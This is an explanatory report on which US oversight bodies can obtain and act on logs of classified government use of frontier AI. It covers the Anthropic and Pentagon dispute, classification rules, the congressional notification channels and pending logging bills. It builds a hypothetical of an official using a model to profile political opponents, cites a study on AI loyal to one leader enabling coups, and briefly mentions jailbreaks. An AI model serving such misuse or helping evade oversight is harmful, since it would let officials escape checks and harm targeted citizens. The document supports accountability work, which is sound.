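# Oversight bodies entitled to see logs of classified government use of frontier AI

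## Classified use of frontier AI and who oversees it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. The United States military and intelligence agencies use such models on classified networks, which are computer systems open only to people with government permission to handle secrets. Officials' prompts and the models' responses on these networks are also secret. The public and most members of Congress cannot see them, and often neither can the company that built the model.

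Several official bodies are responsible for checking that secret government work stays within the law. Most date from the 1970s, when people did this work and left evidence of it in memos, cables and the memories of colleagues. When a frontier model is used, the main evidence is the usage log, which records who used the model and when, what instructions and data they gave it, what it answered and what actions it took. It is far from settled which overseers could obtain such a log and what they could do with it.

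### What agencies use the models for

The firmest evidence comes from a lawsuit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, whose *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. The policy shows what the government wanted to be free to do, but doesn't prove that anyone did these things.

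Officials have also confirmed that frontier models are used in the military's targeting software. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, comparing how ChatGPT, Grok and Claude had performed for troops on Maven, a Palantir system that combines imagery and other data to help find and track targets. In the quoted remarks, Michael discussed speed and user preference but did not say which steps of choosing a target the models carry out.

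Contracts describe some of the intended uses. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. Tools now on classified networks are based on those prototypes. The German broadcaster DW reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed further agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

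Much less is on record about the spy agencies. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* cited unnamed people who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, had been testing Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Their account remains unconfirmed. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, which helps oversee the NSA, argued in the same article that the agency should have such tools.

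### The dispute over "all lawful" use

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction on how it used Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to comply. Before the deadline passed that afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts.

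Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.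 The Pentagon has not waited for the litigation to end, and Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic was complete.

In a finding of fact that neither side contested, the US District Court for the Northern District of California determined that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them by technical means and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model. So even if the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions, Anthropic would have had no direct way to learn of a violation.

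OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract wording that lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". A clause added days later rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data, and the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI wrote that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, because the models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI controls, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. If OpenAI's account of its own deal is accurate, the company has some view of classified use, but the remedy it names for a breach is to end the contract.

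The word "lawful" does not settle much by itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) calls it a floor, and notes that a capable model can combine legally obtained datasets into something that works as surveillance. Someone therefore has to judge each particular use. Common Cause (2026), a government-watchdog group, and two allied organisations wrote to five congressional committees during the dispute, arguing that this was Congress's job, not a contractor's. They asked for regular reports on the AI deployed in classified systems and the rules governing it.

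### Classification, clearance and compartments

American officials classify information by how much its disclosure would damage national security. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance is the government's decision, usually after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with material up to a given level.

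A security clearance alone does not give its holder access to classified information. The holder also needs what officials call need-to-know, meaning that whoever controls the information must agree that the person's work requires it. The most sensitive material is divided into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access. A special access program, for instance, limits its details to named individuals, and people who are not on the list cannot see them even if they hold a Top Secret clearance.

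Members of Congress and federal judges do not go through clearance investigations, because their office entitles them to handle secrets, but their staff do. In practice, need-to-know applies to all of them, and the agency running a program often has a large say in who needs to know about it, including the people meant to oversee it. This also restricts access to usage logs, because a log that contains compartmented material belongs in the same compartment, and reviewers cannot see it unless they have been admitted to that compartment.

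### The overseers

Congress has two intelligence committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. They authorise the intelligence agencies' budgets and question their officials, mostly behind closed doors. The House and Senate armed services committees oversee the military, including the Pentagon's AI use, which accounts for much of the use that officials have confirmed.

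The president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and each party's senior member on the two intelligence committees. The other committee members may wait months for the details. Congress's own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examines how departments spend money and run programs, usually because a committee requests it or a law requires it.

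An inspector general works inside an executive branch department or agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency in the executive branch, reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy and civil liberties.

In the judicial branch, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, approves certain surveillance in secret proceedings under a 1978 law. Its authority is limited to surveillance under that law, so it does not oversee an agency's use of AI in general.

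Some other democracies let their review bodies search an agency's systems directly, without asking the agency to find and hand over records.

### Recording, holding, reading and acting

A hypothetical case helps show what any of these bodies would need. A senior official at an intelligence agency opens a frontier model on a Top Secret network and uploads the names of forty organisers, donors and campaign aides from the party out of power. The official labels the job a counterintelligence check and asks for a profile of each person's associates, travel, debts, religious life and health. The model produces the profiles within hours, using location data that the agency bought from a broker and messages collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants, and the collection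 also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners.

Overseers can find out what an official asked a frontier AI system only if the system recorded it. If the software recorded only that the official logged in at nine and out at eleven, no overseer can reconstruct the request, whatever the law entitles them to see.

Even if the system records everything, whoever holds the log decides whether to keep, copy or delete it. The holder is probably the agency itself, where the official using the AI may outrank the person who runs the server. The AI company may have no copy.

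A body can be entitled to read the log without holding it. The agency's inspector general has a right of access, a legal entitlement to obtain the record on request. But a request requires a reason to ask, and a custodian must then find the right record and deliver it. An intelligence committee could be fully entitled to the log and never ask for it, because a counterintelligence check doesn't look unusual from outside. The FISA court might hear of the matter if someone reported the search of the Section 702 messages as a violation. The court would have no role if the official had used only the purchased location data.

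Suppose the inspector general reads the log and recognizes the significance of the forty names. The inspector general can write a report and refer a possible crime to the Justice Department, but cannot dismiss the official or bring charges. A committee can hold hearings and press for cuts to the agency's budget, but cannot order the profiles destroyed on its own authority. The head of the agency could stop the profiling quickly, but in the worst case is the person who ordered it.

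Public debate tends to confuse these four things. Anthropic could invoke contract terms against forbidden uses but could not see the uses themselves. OpenAI claims that it can verify compliance, which would involve reading records of use but would give it only a limited ability to act on them.

### Arguments for and against outside review

The case for letting outsiders read the logs begins with the fact that secrecy removes nearly all the usual ways of catching abuse. In most of government, reporters investigate, victims complain and sue, and courts force the release of documents. The forty people in the invented case would not know that the profiles exist, so none of them would call a lawyer. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, made a version of this argument to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Guariglia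 said that government secrecy now combines with companies' commercial secrecy to keep plaintiffs and independent auditors from learning how AI surveillance works and is used, and that overclassification obstructs Congress as well. Guariglia added that many protections used to depend on the cost of watching someone, which AI removes. The testimony's examples of AI surveillance already in operation come from China and American police work, so they make abuse on a classified network plausible but do not document any.

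Profiling forty people would once have taken a team of analysts, any of whom might have refused, gone to the inspector general or talked to a reporter. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, argues more broadly that even dictators depend on other people's cooperation, and that AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that dependence, making it easier to monitor and target political opponents. The study's coup scenarios assume AI far more capable than what existed in early 2025, but profiling requires only a model that can read a great deal of data and does as its user asks.

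A model might refuse a request, as a conscientious analyst might, but the supplier can change what it refuses, and government customers press for fewer refusals. In 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic treated this as a fault and worked with the government to fix it. That was surely sensible for disease research, but it also suggests that a model's refusals are a weak substitute for a human colleague's.

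The most obvious objection to outside review is that logs could leak. A foreign intelligence service would like to read a log of an agency's questions because it reveals whom the agency is watching and what it does not yet know. Each additional reader or copy raises the risk. This is a good reason to limit access to a few readers working in secure rooms, but a weaker reason to rule out outside review entirely, since Congress and the courts already handle comparably sensitive secrets.

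Delay is a more serious objection to oversight during military conflict. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend Anthropic's designation, it was wary of "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". That ruling concerned buying models, but the same concern applies more strongly to using them, because a commander under fire cannot wait for a committee to decide. Reviewing a log weeks later does not delay operations, so the objection counts mainly against schemes that require approval in advance.

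Analysts who expect a stranger to read every prompt may also ask fewer speculative questions, even though such questions are part of good intelligence work. The size of this effect is hard to predict, but it probably depends on whether reviewers pursue honest mistakes or only clear abuse.

Agencies already police themselves through lawyers, compliance offices, inspectors general and standing rules. A Pentagon directive, for example, requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons before deployment. These internal checks may well handle everyday errors better than outsiders could, because the people running them know the systems and are there every day. They are least reliable when the person misusing the model outranks the people doing the checking.

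## What is recorded when an agency uses a frontier model, and who holds the record

Agencies say little in public about how they log AI use on classified networks, but the software has similar parts in most organisations, and each part can leave a record. In the hypothetical case of the official who uses a model to profile forty political opponents, the evidence would be spread over several systems, and a reviewer would need records from more than one to reconstruct what happened.

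### One request, step by step

An official signs in, and the agency's identity system records the name, time and machine. The official then opens an application, which may be a plain chat window or a large program such as Maven. The application sends the model the official's request, any documents it has retrieved from agency databases, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions written by the agency or a contractor. The model returns either an answer or an instruction to run a tool, such as a database search. The application runs any requested tool and sends back the result, and this cycle can repeat many times. An AI agent is a system that works through a task this way, acting on files and databases.

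A log of only the typed words could look harmless. An official might type only "complete the attached assessment for each person", with forty names in an uploaded file and private messages coming from a database.

| Part of the record | In the case of the forty names | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which official signed in, when and from which machine | The agency |
| Instructions | The typed request, the uploaded list and the system prompt | Whoever runs the application; the cloud host, if the customer has turned on content logging; the AI company, only if the request passes through systems it runs |
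| Retrieved material | The location data and Section 702 messages sent to the model | Whoever runs the application or the databases |
| Output | The forty profiles | The same organisations as for the instructions |
| Tool actions | Each search, file change or message by an agent | Whoever runs the application or the systems the agent acted on |
| Later decision | Who read the profiles and what they did next | The agency, in its memos, emails and case files |

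The application is the best place to record all this, because nearly everything passes through it. Whoever runs the application, which may be the agency or a contractor such as Palantir, decides how much it saves. The cloud host, the company whose data centre runs the model, can normally record that an account called the model, when, and with how much text. The customer usually chooses whether to record the text itself. In Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, that option is off until the customer turns it on.

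Applications often call the model through one shared account, so the host's log would show that the agency's chat tool sent a request at 10.14, and only the application's own log could connect that request to the official who made it. To save space, software may also store a retrieved document's reference number instead of a copy. If someone later edits or deletes the document, a reviewer can no longer establish what the model was given.

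The decision that follows may not be recorded in the AI system. If the official pastes the profiles into a memo and a colleague opens an investigation based on it, the evidence is in the memo and the case file. Nothing connects those documents to the log unless someone has marked the text as AI output.

### What the AI company can see

Companies that sell access to their models over the internet ordinarily keep business customers' prompts and answers for a limited time, often about 30 days, partly to look for misuse. Under a contract term called zero data retention, the company processes requests on its computers but keeps neither the prompts nor the answers. The term binds only the company, so the customer can still keep its own log, and a government customer may be legally required to.

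On an isolated network, the company supplies a copy of the model to run on machines cut off from the public internet. The prompts and answers stay on those machines, so the company doesn't receive them. This would explain the California court's finding that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. A company might still learn something from invoices, fault reports or cleared employees who help run the system, but none of these is a usage log.

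OpenAI describes a different arrangement, in which it controls the filters around its models and involves staff with security clearances. But a filter can block or flag a request without saving it, so controlling the filters does not show that OpenAI holds a log. That depends on whether the system stores what the filters flag, where it stores it, and whether OpenAI's staff may read it without the Pentagon's permission. Even if they may, they could not publish what they read, because it would be classified.

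A copy held by the company would help oversight because an agency official could not quietly delete it. But it would also give a commercial firm a record of the government's secret questions. Agencies therefore have a good reason, unrelated to hiding abuse, to want zero data retention, which makes the agency's own log more important.

### What agencies must log and keep now

The Federal Records Act applies to classified material too. It covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in conducting public business, if the information is worth preserving as evidence of the agency's decisions and activities. A prompt and answer that shaped an intelligence report very probably qualify. Agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the Archivist of the United States has approved.

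Those schedules let agencies delete short-lived "transitory" records once they no longer need them, and an agency could well classify most chat sessions as transitory. The act also governs keeping records more than creating them. It requires agencies to adequately document their decisions and essential transactions, but does not specifically require software to save every prompt. An agency head who learns of unlawful destruction must notify the Archivist, and the two can seek the Attorney General's help to recover the records. The Archivist does not routinely read classified logs, so in practice enforcement depends on the agency reporting itself.

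Security rules probably do more to ensure that some log exists. Classified systems follow a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory. The catalogue requires audit records that give the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the person or program involved. The agency should be able to use these records to establish that the official opened the model and uploaded a file. But the institute designed them mainly for security, and the basic requirement does not clearly cover the words of a prompt.

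President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 (NSM-25) came with a framework that required agencies to keep annual inventories of their high-impact AI uses. These inventories list systems and their purposes, but not what users asked. President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The framework depended on the memorandum, so it probably no longer binds anyone, though agencies may have kept the rules they wrote to carry it out. The intelligence agencies also have inventories under guidance required by the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, a statute that the new memorandum could not repeal.

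*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) judges that the replacement, NSPM-11, puts speed of adoption first. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles, including accountability, to become contract requirements. Those requirements could include logging. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

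Congress has not settled the matter either. The defence act for fiscal 2026, P.L. 119-60, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a Pentagon-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and governance, a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, and testing standards for the intelligence agencies' AI, but no duty to record prompts and answers. The cybersecurity policy must deal with unauthorised access and with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. It may well lead to more logging in practice, because investigators can hardly study a jailbreak without the text of the prompt.

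Section 1533 of the act also created a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. The team must finish its framework by June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. They worry that the excluded systems could have the highest stakes and be the hardest to monitor. A model that a small classified unit uses for sensitive work could easily have fewer than 500 users.

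### The intelligence bills for fiscal 2027

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, comes closer to requiring usage logs. Its section 703 would have the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, issue guidance on AI agents. In preparing it, the Director would have to "consider" a list of controls, including "policies and procedures to log any actions, as well as associated inputs", but could still reject logging after considering it.

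"Inputs" could plausibly cover the official's instructions and the retrieved documents, which are much of what a reviewer would want. But the clause concerns only what an agent does to intelligence information, and the bill's definition of an agent excludes any system that solely produces information or advice for a person to act on. Whether the clause covered the forty profiles would depend on how the software worked. If the model itself searched the location data and the Section 702 messages, those searches would arguably be actions to log. The clause would not apply if an analyst fetched the same data and pasted it into a chat window, even though the profiles could be identical. The clause also does not specify how long agencies would keep the logs or who could read them.

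S. 4615 is firmer on identity. The Director would have to review, within a year of enactment, whether the agencies' access controls are adequate for AI agents. The review would cover whether agencies can trace each action to the cleared person the agent was acting for, which is difficult with a shared account. Until the review was complete, the Director could not let outside departments use intelligence information in their own agents.

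Under other parts of the bill, Congress would learn more about AI use without getting the logs. Section 702 covers intelligence that informs lethal targeting. The Director would review the agencies' policies within 60 days and their actual workflows within 90, and report to the congressional intelligence committees within 180. The report would identify the AI tools, their tasks and their level of autonomy, and state whether a person must check the output before it goes out. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, would separately study how frontier models could cause targeting errors and "identify the specific point and cause of error". That would be very hard to do for a real mistake without detailed logs, so agencies might keep them because of this provision, even though it doesn't mention logs.

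Section 705 would require a classified report every 180 days on novel AI uses that agencies are considering for the coming year. These include high-impact uses and uses that break a restriction in an agency's own inventory. The committees would learn what agencies plan to do, but would have to ask separately what they had done. One official's misuse of an approved tool would probably never appear in the report, because nobody would have proposed it as a program.

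Section 706 would require labels on AI outputs that go into intelligence for lethal targeting. Each label would identify the model, the task and a contact for questions, and would stay visible to anyone who later handled the material on an intelligence system. An investigator could then trace a target file back to the model that contributed to it, and from there to the log. Profiles of domestic opponents would not need labels because they are unrelated to lethal targeting. For other intelligence, section 703 orders only a study of whether agencies should identify what AI has generated or materially changed.

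The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes section 703 as a review of labelling and access controls, followed by guidance on agents. This description doesn't mention logging, so the committee may not have considered the logging clause central to the section.

The House committee's bill puts more weight on expanding AI use. According to the House Intelligence Committee, it would fund wider access to frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, designate a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, and expand the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. It would also give the intelligence community's inspector general law enforcement powers. The committee's list of main measures includes nothing on usage logs, though it does include a ban on agencies concealing financial information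 from the intelligence committees. Lawmakers are evidently willing to write a blunt disclosure rule when a subject worries them enough, but they have not yet done so for AI.

### The military AI bill

The strongest logging language is in a bill that applies only to the Pentagon. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026. It would create a class of "high-consequence" AI applications, which includes support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects beyond the Pentagon's own systems, autonomous weapons, and analysis of people inside the United States. Before the Pentagon used such an application in real operations, an official at or above the level of an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to determine in writing that it met eight requirements. One is logging and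 record-retention mechanisms "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review".

This is a better standard than a list of data fields because it tests whether someone could use the log to investigate. A record of only sign-ins and sign-outs would fail. The weakness is that the official who applies the standard works for the Secretary of Defense, and the requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application". The bill sets no minimum retention period and names no outside reader for the logs.

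The Secretary would instead notify the House and Senate Armed Services Committees at least 15 days before the first operational deployment of a category of high-consequence application. The notice would describe the application, its missions, the testing and the safeguards, and identify the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances affecting national security, the Secretary could send the notice up to 48 hours after deployment, with a statement of the reasons. The requirement would apply only to the first deployment in each category. After telling the committees that the Pentagon uses AI to recommend targets, the Secretary would not have to notify them of later recommendations, or of the misuse of a tool that a senior official has already approved. An annual briefing would cover how the Pentagon was carrying out these rules.

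AI companies would also have to file reports, mostly about the model rather than the people using it. A company that supplies a frontier model would have 72 hours to report theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or tampering with its training data or safety filters. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model. The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees.

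If an official asked a model to profile political opponents and the model complied, that would not be one of the listed incidents unless the Secretary decided that it called for timely notice. Even then, a company without access to the classified network could not report it. The bill's list of government offices that must receive the companies' reports includes no inspector general, although the Secretary may add recipients.

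Section 6 of S. 4656 would forbid much of the profiling itself. The Defense Department could not use AI to build dossiers on Americans in the United States, map their associations or track their routines. The section exempts counterintelligence work that identifies or assesses a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the department's people, facilities or operations. The official in the invented case called the job a counterintelligence check, so the dispute would be about whether such a threat existed, and the log would be among the best evidence. The ban would cover the NSA, which is part of the department, but not the CIA.

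The bill's remaining sections cover autonomous weapons. The Secretary would have to certify certain systems to the defence committees 30 days before fielding them, and Congress would have to approve others by name in a joint resolution. Here too, the committees would receive certifications, summaries and legal opinions.

Neither S. 4656 nor the logging, reporting and labelling sections of S. 4615 would give a committee, court, inspector general or any other reviewer the usage logs or the ability to search them directly. Better logging would still help these bodies because there would be records to request, but they would have to use their existing powers to obtain them.

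### Where the bills stand

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. S. 4615 went onto the Senate's calendar on 20 May, and the committee's written report followed on 5 August. The House committee had approved its own intelligence bill by late July (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it and appears to have gone no further as a standalone bill.

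Their best chance is probably the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass and often uses to carry other legislation. The intelligence act for fiscal 2025 became law as a division of that year's defence act. This year's bill has had an unusually hard time. The House rejected the rule for debating it by 198 votes to 224 on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and passed the bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version for the same reason. The House also arranged to attach a voter identification measure that Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass.

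In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. The Senate Appropriations Committee's budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, cites the Senate's own bill, S. 4784, as the defence authorisation act for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no text agreed by both chambers.

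The defence bills also have AI provisions. Basumallik and colleagues compared the committee versions in July and found measures on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, using AI agents at scale and increasing competition among suppliers. The House version would also require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force with AI-enabled systems, and the Senate version sets out more detailed rules for autonomous weapons. None of the provisions they describe would send usage logs outside the department. Negotiators could still add language from S. 4615 or S. 4656 to a final defence act. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

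## Congressional committees: what they are told and what they can compel

The two congressional intelligence committees have a strong claim to usage logs under the statutes on intelligence oversight, although those statutes don't mention AI. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, the head of any agency involved in intelligence must provide "any information or material concerning intelligence activities" that the agency controls and that either committee requests for its work. A record of an analyst's session with a frontier model easily fits that description. But a committee has to know enough to request such a record, and most of what it knows comes from the agency.

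### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* make the president responsible for keeping both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. A report on a significant planned activity or a significant failure must be in writing, give the relevant facts and explain why the activity or failure matters. Agencies can go ahead with an activity without the committees' approval.

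The law does not define "significant", and the Director of National Intelligence sets the standards for these reports. An agency would probably report a decision to give every analyst a frontier model, but not what one analyst did with it. In the invented case of the forty political opponents, the president's duty to promptly report illegal intelligence activity is more relevant. But someone in the executive branch would first have to learn of the profiling and conclude that it was illegal. The agency's lawyers could argue that it was legal because the official labeled it "counterintelligence".

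Agencies must inform the committees and meet their requests only "to the extent consistent with due regard for" protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters from unauthorised disclosure. An agency could read this as permission to withhold its most sensitive logs, but Congress also provided that nothing in the law authorises an agency to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure. Read together, the two provisions more naturally mean that an agency may control how it delivers a log, for example by showing it to a few people in a secure room, but may not simply refuse, though the courts have not settled the point.

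A committee can request logs without suspecting a violation. It could ask for every session in a given month in which a model handled information about Americans, or for a random sample of all sessions. An agency might well reply with a summary, and the committee would then have to decide whether getting the logs was worth a dispute with the agency.

### Gang of Eight notice

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first issue a finding, a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding normally goes to both full intelligence committees before the action starts.

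The president may send a covert action finding only to the Gang of Eight when this is "essential" to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital American interests. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this option to 1980 legislation. The president must give written reasons, and after 180 days must either open the finding to every member of the intelligence committees or send the eight a new statement of reasons. The law sets no limit on renewals. Since 2010 it has required the president to tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and to describe it in general terms.

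The statute also allows for cases in which the president gives no advance notice. The president must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the statute does not define. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding on arms sales to Iran that instructed the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them.

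If the CIA used a frontier model to run a covert influence campaign abroad, the presidential finding authorizing the campaign would have to name the agencies taking part, but not the software. If the agency later let the model act with less supervision, the president would have to decide whether the change was significant enough to report to the intelligence committees, considering factors such as danger to life, cost and any need for new legal authority.

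Most known uses of frontier models are not covert actions, because the definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, as well as traditional counterintelligence and military activities. The Gang of Eight option therefore doesn't apply when an agency uses a model to sift intercepted messages or to profile forty Americans. Any required notice must go to the full committees. Presidents have not always followed this rule, for example with the wiretapping program that began in 2001.

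### The military channel

The armed forces operate mainly under Title 10 of the U.S. Code and the intelligence agencies mainly under Title 50. The military sends its notices to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber, known in law as the defence committees.

| What the executive must report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities in general | Both intelligence committees | Continuously, and in advance for significant plans |
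| Covert action | Both intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts |
| Military operations to kill or capture particular people, defend US or partner forces, or free captives | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Sensitive military cyber operations | Defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| A new special access program | Defence committees | At least 30 days before it starts |

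Section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the rule on lethal and capture operations, does not specify what a notice must contain, and the Secretary of Defense writes the procedures. A notice about a strike could omit that a model helped pick the target, unless a committee insisted on knowing.

The cyber rule, section 395, is narrower than it looks in the table. The U.S. Code applies it to operations with at least a medium risk of problems such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, and to others that the Secretary selects. It does not cover targets with which the United States is in publicly acknowledged hostilities. A separate rule still requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon. Neither rule covers covert action, which the president reports to the intelligence committees.

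Special access programs are reported separately, under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section. Each year the Pentagon gives the defence committees a description of each program, with its milestones and costs. The Secretary may leave out information that would harm national security if included, but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Programs with information left out in this way are called "waived".

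The statute does not require reporting on waived programs to be oral, although people often describe it that way. An older Department of Defense directive set rules for written material that the Pentagon would send to Congress. The material had to stay in the Pentagon's custody, and nobody could store a copy elsewhere without approval from the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), which replaced that directive, makes the Pentagon's special access office responsible for keeping records of what it has given Congress. A committee trying to establish what its previous chair knew might therefore have to ask the Pentagon.

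The defence committees have an unusual protection that the intelligence committees lack. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, which mainly covers another class of restricted military programs, forbids the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from taking any action that limits the defence committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction.

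### One AI system in two channels

Suppose the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, share a frontier model. This is realistic because the two have long had the same director and headquarters. An NSA analyst asks the model to map a foreign telephone network. The intelligence committees oversee this because it is intelligence work, but nobody has to notify them of individual sessions.

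A week later, a Cyber Command officer asks the same model to use the map to plan an attack that shuts the network down. The attack would be a military operation, and the defence committees would receive a notice if it met the test in section 395. In 2018 Congress classified clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, so this one would not need a presidential finding or a covert action notice to the intelligence committees.

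If the model misread the network and the attack cut off a hospital, the mistake would be in the analyst's session and the decision to attack in the officer's. The intelligence committees may know only about the model, and the defence committees only about the attack. Both could ask for more, but they have no obvious reason to.

A special access program would widen the gap. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), the intelligence committees may see only the department's special access programs that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary designates as intelligence or intelligence-related. The department therefore has a large say in which committees oversee a shared tool.

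Writing about space in August 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that barriers between military and intelligence special access programs impede its oversight. It asked for an annual briefing at which officials would withhold no compartmented information about space. In the same document, five Republican senators wrote that during Israel's war in Gaza, the Secretary of Defense told Congress about pauses in weapons shipments, but the Director of National Intelligence did not report any changes in intelligence support. They pointed out that Congress had never placed the same notification requirements on the Director.

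Overlapping membership helps somewhat. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Angus King and Mark Kelly, for example, sit on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees. A senator who had heard what each committee was told could connect the two accounts, but might not be free to discuss the connection with colleagues or staff who had heard only one.

### What members can do with what they hear

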